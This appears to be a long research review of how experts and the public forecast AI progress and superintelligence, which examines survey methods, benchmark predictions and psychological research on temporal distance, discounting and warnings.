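The FrontierMath result also hides an overreaction to OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model, which scored about 24%. People who answered before the announcement predicted too low a score, and those who answered afterwards predicted one about 10% too high. The analyst himself had made a larger error, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% that year.

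Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared how well superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that researchers had done better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. He wrote that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

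The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Murphy and colleagues reported that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm it.

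Todd also scored his other forecasts. On the LEAP panel, he had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. He blames the error on his often choosing forecasts between the old trend and the faster one seen since 2024. In early 2025, when he made that choice, nobody could tell whether the faster progress would last, but it did.

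### Forecasts that came too early

The most famous predictions about AI have been much less accurate, and they erred in the opposite direction, by expecting progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

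*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks twelve of what it calls the loudest predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five and marked four of them as missed. The misses were Hinton's prediction, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The only hit was the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

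Three of these misses came from company leaders, the group that Todd considered only slightly too optimistic. The two verdicts are compatible because a pass-or-fail grade ignores how late a prediction comes true. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and such a grade would count that as a miss whether it came true a year late or never. Graders also tend to ignore hedges. Hinton had added that it might take ten years, and Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025.

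### Who chooses the claims

A list of widely publicized predictions will contain many early dates, because predictions that little will happen soon rarely get much attention. Superintelligence forecasts have a further bias because, until superintelligence arrives, a prediction that it will come by a given year can only fail or remain unresolved. Someone who predicted 2025 has already been wrong, while someone who predicted 2090 won't be counted wrong for decades, even if superintelligence arrives next year and 2025 turns out to have been much closer.

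Scoring benchmark forecasts before their deadline creates the opposite bias, because the record score on a fixed test can rise but not fall. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already be shown to be too low, but not yet too high. Todd scored several such forecasts, so his count of misses leans towards underestimates. He does acknowledge that his revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

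Whether forecasters seem to expect too much progress or too little also depends on which quantities are scored. In an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

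Revenue has since broken this pattern by growing faster than forecast. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast AI progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. However, forecasts that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment have so far been right.

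### From benchmarks to superintelligence

People who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also be underestimating how soon superintelligence will arrive, because both forecasts depend on a belief about how fast AI improves. If forecasters expected the fast trend to fade and it didn't, they probably made the same mistake when forecasting superintelligence. The 2022 tournament offers some support for this. Superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, and they also made larger errors on the four AI questions, giving an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

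A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that the wait will last several decades. He and Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, disagreed less about future scores than about what those scores mean for real work. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the political commentator Richard Hanania grants that those who predicted rapid improvement were right, but finds it more puzzling as a result that the expected growth and job losses have not appeared.

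The survey result is weaker than it looks, because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040. It compares people with short timelines to people with slightly longer ones, so it provides little evidence about people who don't expect HLMI until 2080. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had a wider range of opinion, and it showed no link between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk. But those beliefs concerned how dangerous the future is rather than when superintelligence will arrive.

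When a forecast about AI progress proves wrong, how far the forecaster should revise the expected date of superintelligence depends on the reason for the error. In an invented case, a forecaster in 2025 expects AI to master a mathematics benchmark in 2030 and superintelligence to follow 15 years later, in 2045. AI masters the benchmark in 2026.

| What she concludes | New date for superintelligence |
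|---|---|
| The benchmark was easier than it looked | 2045 |
| One stage finished four years early and the rest will take as long as before | 2041 |
| All progress is five times as fast as she thought, so 20 years' worth takes four | 2029 |

The first reading has some support, since Epoch AI notes that models can sometimes guess FrontierMath answers with an informal argument instead of solving the problem. Revenue growth counts against it, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. The third reading depends on the slowest part of the work speeding up as much as the fastest, which one benchmark cannot show.

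Many forecasters may not have connected their date for HLMI with their date for AI solving a major mathematics problem. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' date for HLMI was 2042, 12 years before their median date for solving a problem like the Millennium ones. The two dates are consistent, because HLMI only has to beat people at every task, and people haven't solved most of those problems. Someone who held both views could therefore learn that AI had solved such a problem 28 years early and see no reason to change their HLMI date. Like Anthropic's capabilities index, the benchmark record should mainly change the forecasts of people whose late dates depend on expecting slow progress in the skills that benchmarks test.

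## When the public expects superintelligence

In mid-2023, the median American adult expected superintelligence in about five years. AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey that autumn expected to wait 24 years just for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of its LEAP panel, the public expected AI to complete a particular kind of software work later than the experts did.

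### A survey that left the terms undefined

The American figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has run since 2021. Its main subject is sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports that the main survey had 1,232 respondents in 2021 and 1,169 in April and May 2023.

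The question about superintelligence appeared only in a one-time supplement, for which Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis surveyed 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 (*Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023). They recruited people from commercial online panels and weighted the answers to match the US census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

The Sentience Institute reported that the public's median guess was two years until someone creates the first AGI, and five years until the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence. Those guesses put AGI in mid-2025 and the other two in mid-2028. In December 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in August 2032, about four times as long a wait as the public expected for AGI.

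The researchers defined "robots/AIs", "large language models" and "sentience" for respondents but left the three milestones undefined, because they wanted a baseline of what people expect when they hear those terms. They also pointed out that experts don't agree on definitions. Their choice is reasonable, but it means nobody knows what events respondents had in mind when they estimated the dates.

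Judging by the medians, many respondents seem not to have used these terms as the field does. AGI and human-level AI usually mean much the same thing, yet the public's date for AGI was three years earlier. The public also expected superintelligence no later than human-level AI. Earlier in the questionnaire, respondents had said whether they would ban "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", which may have blurred the terms further. They had also answered questions about human extinction, which may have made powerful AI seem closer.

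An older American survey did define its milestone. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 adults in 2018 about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, an easier test than the one in AI Impacts' surveys. The median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028. That was also early by researchers' standards, but an answer so close to 50% is hard to interpret. People with no idea may say "about fifty-fifty" for whatever year they are asked about, which would put the median date near that year.

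### How "already here" and "never" change a median

The median wait depends on how analysts treat people who don't give a number of years. Suppose ten people answer a survey question about when they expect superintelligence. Two say it is already here, five give waits of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 years, two say it will never arrive, and one doesn't know.

| Treatment | Answers counted | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
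| Count "already here" as 0 and drop "never" | 0, 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 years |
| Drop both | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 10 years |
| Count "already here" as 0 and "never" as later than any date | 0, 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, never, never | 10 years |
| Drop "already here" and count "never" as later than any date | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, never, never | 20 years |

The same ten opinions give a median of anywhere from 5 to 20 years, depending on the treatment. All four treatments leave out the person who doesn't know. If an interviewer presses that person for a number and gets "5", the median with everyone counted is 7.5 years.

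The AIMS medians leave out people who answered "never", so they describe only people who think the milestone is possible. Saying "the median American expects superintelligence in five years" therefore slightly misstates the result. In the main survey, Pauketat and colleagues also counted "already" as 0, the treatment that gives the shortest wait in the example.

The coding also affects the survey's one comparison over time, in which the median wait for sentient AI fell from 10 years in 2021 to 5 in 2023. In 2021, respondents had to type 0 if they thought sentient AI would never exist and −1 if they thought it already did. In 2023, the researchers reversed the two codes. If someone in 2021 missed the instruction and typed 0 to mean "zero years from now", the analysis would have dropped that answer as a "never". If the two "already here" people in the invented example make this mistake, the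 median rises from 5 years to 10. Reversing the codes could therefore produce a drop like the reported one even if opinions had not changed.

It is unclear how many people made this mistake. The survey data are public, and the survey separately asked whether sentient AI already exists, so a researcher could look for mismatched answers. Even without this problem, the drop is weak evidence. Pauketat and colleagues found that it was not statistically significant, and they describe it as three years although the medians they report differ by five. Between the same two waves, the probability that people gave to AI becoming sentient within 100 years did rise significantly.

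### What Swedes expected in 2024

A Swedish survey that kept the "never" answers got very different results. For *When Will AI Transform Society*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer online or on paper between June and October 2024, and 1,026 (25%) responded. A random sample is a better basis for national figures than volunteers from online panels, although people interested in AI may still have been more likely to reply.

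For each of six developments, respondents first said whether AI would lead to it. Those who said yes then chose one of six periods, from less than a year to more than 20 years. The table combines some of the periods and adds the median for people who gave a date.

| Development | Within 5 years | 6–10 years | 11–20 years | More than 20 years | Never | Median among those giving a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
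| Major medical breakthroughs | 22% | 35% | 21% | 4% | 17% | 6–10 years |
| Major increase in unemployment | 9% | 19% | 11% | 2% | 59% | 6–10 years |
| Major improvement in living standards | 7% | 14% | 16% | 4% | 60% | 6–10 years |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 13% | 15% | 10% | 1% | 61% | 6–10 years |
| Superintelligent machines that people cannot control | 3% | 6% | 14% | 11% | 66% | 11–15 years |
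| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as people | 5% | 8% | 10% | 5% | 72% | 11–15 years |

If "never" counts as an answer, it was the median Swedish response for both uncontrollable superintelligence and machines that can do every job. Excluding "never", as the AIMS researchers did, gives a median of about 15 years for uncontrollable superintelligence, or roughly 2039, which is still three times as long as the American median.

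The Swedish question was narrower, though, because it covered only superintelligent machines "that become impossible for humans to control". The 66% who said this would never happen include an unknown number who expect superintelligence but think people will keep control of it.

Fors Connolly and colleagues call the question about jobs their AGI item. Most Swedes doubted that what it describes would ever happen, but those who expected it mostly expected it fairly soon. Only 5% of respondents chose "more than 20 years", fewer than the 8% who chose 6 to 10 years. These figures don't support the paper's summary, which puts the public's expected date for AGI more than 20 years away.

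The researchers thought that knowledge of AI might affect the dates people gave, since predicting when something will happen seems to take more knowledge than predicting whether it will. Respondents rated their own knowledge on a four-point scale. For five of the six developments, this rating had no significant relationship with the date. For the sixth, uncontrollable superintelligence, people who claimed more knowledge gave slightly later dates (a correlation of 0.14).

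Even that link may not be real. People who claimed more knowledge tended to be younger, and younger people gave later dates for superintelligence. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that allowing for age would reduce the correlation of 0.14 to about 0.09, which could easily arise by chance among the roughly 320 people who gave a date. Fors Connolly and colleagues also checked four traits against six dates, and about one of those 24 correlations should look significant by chance alone. Self-rated knowledge was more closely related to people's general outlook on AI. Those who claimed more knowledge were much more likely to belong to a group that expected AI to bring benefits than to a group that expected little from AI of any kind.

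### Early dates for a word, late dates for a task

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median forecast in LEAP's spring 2026 survey was that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2037. The experts' median was seven years earlier.

A superintelligence could do eight-hour programming tasks, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 should expect AI to manage these tasks by then, nine years before the public's date. The two surveys questioned different people three years apart, so no one person necessarily holds both views. LEAP's public group is also unusual because, even though it is weighted to match the US population, it consists largely of people who took an active part in earlier research. But it would be surprising if such people were far more sceptical about AI than everyone else, so the reversal needs another explanation.

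| Milestone | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, undefined for the public (2023) | 2028 | 2047, for machines that do every task better and more cheaply |
| Machines that can do every job (Sweden, 2024; researchers, 2023) | 72% say never | 2116 |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability (2026) | 2037 | 2030 |

Differences in meaning explain much of this pattern. "Human-level AI" could mean a chatbot that converses as well as a person, and "superintelligence" one that knows more facts than anybody does. A person who first used ChatGPT in early 2023 might sensibly expect both within five years. A question about every job, or about a full day's programming, rules out these less demanding meanings and makes people think about what the machine would have to do. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that asking about jobs made their respondents more sceptical, because AI researchers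 also give much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

Zhang and Dafoe's result counts against this explanation, since their respondents gave an early date for a milestone that the survey defined. However, the milestone was still fairly abstract, and Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities rather than a number of years. None of these surveys ran a proper test, which would give a random half of the sample a definition of superintelligence and the other half only the word.

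Some respondents may have given early dates because they think advanced AI already exists, though the evidence for this is about sentience rather than superintelligence. According to the Sentience Institute, 18% of Americans in 2021 thought sentient AI already existed. In the 2023 supplement, 20% did, and 10% thought ChatGPT was sentient.

The belief that superintelligence has already arrived cannot account for most of the short wait. If 20% of the people counted in the superintelligence median held this belief, about another 30% must have expected superintelligence within five years for the median to be five years. Removing the first group would lengthen the median wait, but many of the remaining respondents would still expect superintelligence very soon.

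Guessing probably matters more. The AIMS question openly invites guesses, and many respondents had little else to base an answer on. In late 2024, 38% of a nationally representative sample were not sure whether sentient AI already existed (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Almost half had none of the listed experiences with AI, which included talking to an AI, reading a book about AI ethics and discussing AI with a friend. People like this can still type a number when asked for one, and small round numbers come to mind easily. Choosing from a list of periods that runs to "more than 20 years" would pull guesses towards later dates.

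LEAP's respondents also seem not to have extrapolated from a trend. The public's median forecast was that AI would complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so reaching eight hours in 2037 implies a doubling time of about seven years. METR's measurements at the time showed doublings every few months. The experts' medians imply a doubling time of nearly three years, so they were not simply extending the trend either. These calculations combine medians from separate questions, which need not describe any one person's view, but that cannot explain a gap between a few months and seven years.

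In the Swedish survey, people who expected one development early tended to expect the others early too. Respondents' dates for machines that do every job and for uncontrollable superintelligence had a correlation of 0.70. This could reflect a considered view of how fast AI is improving. But their dates for higher unemployment and for better living standards were also correlated, at 0.59, so some people may favour early dates and others late ones, whatever the question.

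When people guess, their answers are sensitive to the survey's format, and when a survey doesn't define its terms, people can give a date for something easier than superintelligence. Together, these problems could produce both the early dates Americans gave and the late ones in LEAP. The public's five-year figure is therefore poor evidence that people have thought about superintelligence and concluded that it is near.

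### Whether the public has changed its mind

There is very little evidence on whether the public's expected date has moved. None of these surveys has asked the public for a superintelligence date twice in the same words. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 question can't serve as a baseline for the AIMS figures because it used a different milestone and answer format.

The public's answers have changed little on the most closely related questions that surveys have repeated. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that 17% of Americans thought sentient AI already existed, about the same as in 2021 and 2023, despite the release of ChatGPT after the 2021 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP, the public's average rating of AI's likely effect on society by 2040 rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 on Nate Silver's ten-point scale between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The superforecasters'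 rating rose much more. Neither question is about when superintelligence will arrive, but the answers to both suggest that advances in AI have changed the public's beliefs less than the headlines might lead one to expect.

A new poll would need a comparable sample as well as the same wording. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions both to their usual kind of sample and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website researchers use to recruit participants. Although they chose Prolific's "representative sample" option, the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. For example, only 11% of the Prolific group thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 17% of the usual sample. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap in most of the attitudes examined, so reweighting would not reliably remove it. A researcher who compared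 a 2026 Prolific poll with the 2023 supplement could easily mistake a difference between the samples for a change in public opinion.

The February 2026 report on the Prolific comparison still repeats the old figure that Americans expect AGI, superintelligence and other advanced AI "within 2–5 years", which was counted from 2023. The public's median date for AGI passed in mid-2025. Only asking the question again would show whether those respondents think AGI has arrived or now expect it later.

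## How distance in time affects concern: theory and evidence from other risks

Temporal distance is how far away in time an event feels to someone. A person can expect superintelligence in five years and still not feel that it is near, so surveys that record only an expected date, like the 2023 American survey, don't measure temporal distance. The idea that people worry more and do more about a danger when it feels closer comes mainly from research on other subjects, especially climate change.

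Temporal distance is easy to confuse with the stated date, with probability and with discounting. The table uses a flood to separate them.

| Quantity | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Stated date | In what year do you expect the river to flood your street? |
| Temporal distance | From 1 (very close) to 7 (very distant), how far away does that flood feel? |
| Probability | How likely is a flood by 2035? |
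| Discounting | How much would you pay today to prevent a certain flood in 2035, compared with the same flood next week? |

One piece of news can affect several of these at once. Suppose a hydrologist moves the forecast date of a flood from 2050 to 2030. The flood now feels closer to a 70-year-old resident, she is more likely to live to see it, and preventing it is worth more to her today. If she then buys sandbags, it is hard to tell which of these changes led her to do so.

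### Abstract and concrete pictures

The best-known theory of how distance affects thinking is construal level theory, where a "construal" is the way a person pictures something. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman proposed that people picture distant events in terms of a few general features and near ones in terms of details. Someone moving house next year might think of a fresh start, then think of boxes and the van the night before the move. Trope and Liberman suggest that people form this habit because they usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, and that the habit persists even when they know just as much about a distant event as about a near one.

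The theory predicts that people give more weight to an event's abstract meaning, and less to its details, when the event is further away. In one of Trope and Liberman's examples, "helping another person" sounds more attractive than giving a dollar to a homeless person in the subway late at night, so people should like the idea more when the occasion is far off. "Cheating" sounds worse than peeking at a neighbour's exam to compare answers, so the theory predicts that people will judge it more harshly when the exam is far off. Appeals to principle should therefore be more persuasive when the event is distant.

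The theory suggests that someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 will think about humanity losing control, while someone who expects it in 2028 will think about their job and savings. A moral argument for restraint might therefore persuade more people while the date seems far away. The theory doesn't predict in general which group will worry more, because either prospect could be more frightening.

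Research on goals gives a reason to expect people to act more when an event is near. In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) point out that people given a specific goal tend to achieve more than people told to do their best. If nearness makes people think in specifics, it should help them act on what they already want. Both predictions could be true, because distance might make people's principles clearer while nearness might help them carry out a plan.

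### The original experiments and the large replication

In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description and an abstract one. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The next-year group chose the abstract description more often, and the two groups' averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations (the effect size, d). With so few participants, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18, just below what psychologists conventionally call a small effect (0.2), to 1.66.

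*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment in 78 laboratories. It also tested the theory's claims about distance in space, social distance and likelihood. The four experiments included 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions, with more than 2,900 in each experiment. A positive effect in the table means people chose more abstract descriptions for the more distant case.

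| Distance | Near and far versions | Original effect (participants) | Replication effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 (32) | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 (68) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A person like or unlike oneself | – | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A 95% or 5% chance that a friend will move house | – | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

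In the test of distance in time, the next-year group chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and the tomorrow group chose 9.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the next-year group would outscore a random member of the tomorrow group about 52% of the time, compared with 74% under the original effect. The extra distance hardly changed the descriptions people chose, even though they felt it. When Calderon and colleagues asked people how distant "tomorrow" and "next year" felt, the answers differed by 0.98 standard deviations.

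The result for social distance contradicted the theory because of a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions tended to sound more flattering, and participants described people like themselves more kindly. The effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

Calderon and colleagues also explain how hundreds of earlier experiments could have supported the theory. Those experiments typically had about 70 participants, enough to detect an effect of about 0.7 reliably. Detecting an effect of 0.08 equally reliably would take nearly 5,000. If the true effect is that small, most studies of 70 people will find nothing, and the few that find something will greatly exaggerate it. If journals then publish mainly the positive results, the effect will look large and consistent to readers.

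*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, attributes the failure to how the laboratories ran it, citing inattentive participants, poor translations, people answering in a second language, and confusing or weak ways of suggesting distance. It also reports a new study and a reanalysis of some of the project's data, both of which found an effect of time.

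Some of these objections don't fit the results well. When Calderon and colleagues excluded everyone who misremembered the instructions, the effect of time was still 0.08, though its interval then included zero. The effect did not vary noticeably between languages, and it was no larger in laboratories where people felt the difference in distance more strongly. But the project measured abstract thinking with a single questionnaire, and another measure might show a larger effect.

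A separate project also counts against the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (SIPS, 2025), a conference summary, reports that researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples 2.5 times the original size, and 19 failed to replicate. Distance in time may affect how abstractly people think, but the effect looks too small to explain much about how they respond to a risk.

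The evidence for the prediction about principle is no stronger. In 2008, Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly when they imagined it happening next year instead of tomorrow. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, repeated the study with 116 students in Belgrade. The students read about three acts that break a moral rule but do little harm, such as eating a dead pet, and rated them from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable). The average rating was −2.32 for next year and −2.44 for tomorrow, a negligible difference. There was still no effect when these data were combined with those from the Israeli original and an American replication, for a total of 210 participants.

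Social distance did matter in the Belgrade studies, where students judged acts about 0.6 standard deviations more harshly from another person's viewpoint than from their own. This gives some support to the idea that people are stricter at a distance, but a changed forecast alters only the distance in time.

### Discounting

People may also care less about a distant harm just because they would have to wait for it, however they picture it. Trope and Liberman's review of earlier research reports that the value people place on an outcome falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more gradually. A hyperbolic formula describes this pattern:

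V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is how much the outcome would matter if it happened now, D is the delay in years, k is how steeply the person discounts, and V is how much the outcome matters to them today. Exponential discounting, the usual assumption in economics, reduces the value by the same proportion every year:

V = A/(1 + r)ᴰ

The table shows how much of its weight a harm keeps under each formula, with both k and r set to 0.1 for illustration.

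| Years until the harm | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 6% |
| 20 | 33% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 75% |

Under the hyperbolic formula, moving a forecast from 30 years away to 20 raises the harm's weight by a third, and moving it from 20 to 3 more than doubles the weight. A one-year revision matters more when the harm is close. Going from 30 years to 29 adds less than 3% to the weight, while going from 3 to 2 adds more than 8%. Under the exponential formula, a one-year revision adds 10% however far away the harm is.

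These formulas give a clearer reason than construal level theory to expect a nearer date to lead to action. Suppose a precaution costs 60 units today and prevents a harm of 100. With hyperbolic discounting, the harm counts as only 25 if it is 30 years away, which is too little to justify the precaution, but as 77 if it is 3 years away, which is enough.

The cost of acting can also come nearer, which has the opposite effect. Suppose a safety rule will cost 60 units when it starts and prevent a harm of 100 units ten years later. Twenty years before the start, the cost weighs 60/3, or 20, and the harm weighs 100/4, or 25, so the hyperbolic discounter supports the rule. On the day it starts, the cost weighs the full 60 and the harm 100/2, or 50, so the same person opposes it. An exponential discounter would never switch, because the ratio of the discounted cost to the discounted harm stays the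 same. People who discount hyperbolically can therefore sincerely support restraint that begins in the future and then reject it when it is due to begin.

Much of the research behind these formulas concerns money, and it gives reasons not to use a single value of k for everything. According to Trope and Liberman, people discount losses less steeply than gains, and $1,000 less steeply than $10. People may also dread a bad event, which makes the wait itself unpleasant. A catastrophe is a very large loss, so a person might discount it much less than the table suggests. The formulas also treat the harm as certain. If someone gives it only a 20% chance, a simple extension is to multiply its weight by 0.2. A forecast that raises that chance could then matter more than one that only changes the date.

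### Climate change

For years, many campaigners and psychologists thought people did too little about climate change because it seemed a problem for later generations in distant places. Spence and colleagues studied how people in Britain saw it. Between January and March 2010, the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,822 people aged 15 and over.

Of these respondents, 41% said climate change was already affecting Britain, and very few thought the effects were more than 50 years away or would never come. About 53% expected their local area to be affected, but 46% agreed that climate change would mostly affect developing countries, so many people saw it as both a local problem and a distant one.

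Spence and colleagues found that people who saw climate change as closer were more concerned about it. Together, their measures of distance accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern. People who saw climate change as closer were also more willing to use less energy. Accounting for concern removed about three-quarters of that link, which is consistent with the idea that closeness makes people concerned and concern makes them willing to act. However, people who thought developing countries would suffer most were more willing to cut their energy use, perhaps because they thought it unfair that others should suffer for Britain's emissions.

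The 54% overstates the importance of time, because construal level theory counts uncertainty as a form of distance. The study's measure of uncertainty included whether people thought climate change was exaggerated and whether they thought humans had caused it. Someone who thinks a danger is exaggerated will naturally worry less about it, whatever its date. The survey also asked everyone only once, so it can't show whether people worried before or after they came to see the danger as close. Worried people may pay more attention to news of local floods, which could make the danger seem closer. And respondents reported what they were prepared to do, which may differ from what they did.

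Experiments can separate cause from effect by making climate change seem nearer to some participants than to others. In the two experiments in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, participants with a distant focus relied more on their scepticism when deciding whether to support climate action, and those with a near focus relied more on fear. This suggests that the same message could affect people differently, depending on how sceptical or afraid they already were. In *Whose house is on fire*, Seger, Burkardt and colleagues made climate change seem closer in time and socially, and described the effects as inconsistent.

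*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) is the broadest review of whether making climate change seem closer leads people to act. It covers opinion polls, studies of the link between distance and action, and experiments. It concludes that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, that people who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and that making it seem closer doesn't reliably increase action.

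The psychologist Ben Newell summarises a review of the evidence in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). The review covered 30 studies of attempts to change how distant climate change seemed, as well as 27 polls. In American polling data from 1997, almost half of respondents said climate change was already occurring. In some of the studies, people watched videos about the effects of climate change either locally or far away, and both groups ended up with similar intentions.

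Real events may raise concern more than videos do. The share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% to 42% between 2018 and 2022, and Newell says the bushfires of 2019–20 were almost certainly the cause. But he doubts that reduced psychological distance adds anything to the explanation. The fires destroyed homes and filled the news for weeks, so people had several new reasons to worry.

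Climate change is an imperfect parallel for superintelligence. If most people already think climate change is here, telling them so can't make it feel much closer. Views on when superintelligence will arrive could shift more, since two-thirds of Swedes in the 2024 survey said an uncontrollable version would never arrive. The climate results therefore don't rule out that nearer dates would affect concern among people who now see superintelligence as remote or impossible, but they make it unsafe to assume so.

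### Threat without a way to respond

Newell suggests that campaigners would do better to persuade people that they can act and that their actions will work. This idea is central to the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). In her model, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, that is, whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out.

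| Threat | Efficacy | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | Ignore the warning |
| High | High | Reduce the danger |
| High | Low | Reduce the fear, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or distrusting the source |

A nearer date increases the threat but can also reduce efficacy, because many responses take time. A family told that the river will flood in ten years can raise the wiring, buy insurance or move. If the flood is coming tonight and the only road is closed, they can do much less. The same may be true of superintelligence. Few people can influence it alone, and governments need years to negotiate and enforce an international agreement. A person who moves their expected date from 2045 to 2028 might conclude that it is too late to do anything.

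The evidence for a backlash is weaker than the model implies. Tannenbaum and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015) combined studies of frightening messages, mostly about health. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by about 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they told people what to do, but the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. Feeling unable to act effectively therefore seems more likely to weaken people's response to a threat than to reverse it.

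### Warnings that prove false

People also soon find out whether a warning about the near future was right. If the date passes and nothing happens, they may take the next warning less seriously, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

Some false alarms are worth accepting. If being caught in a tornado is 50 times as bad as spending an hour in a shelter, a family should take shelter whenever the chance of being hit is above 2%. A weather service that issued warnings at exactly that level would be giving good advice even though 98 out of 100 warnings would be false alarms.

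False alarms can do harm, though. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes caused more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. By contrast, *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), a study of how people in the Carolinas responded to two hurricanes in 1996, found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people evacuated.

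The difference between the hazards may explain the contrast. When a hurricane changes course, the people who evacuated can see on the news that it came ashore somewhere else, but when a tornado warning expires, there may be no visible evidence that the threat was real. A predicted date for superintelligence that passes without its arrival is more like the tornado warning, because the public can't easily tell a narrow miss from a baseless prediction.

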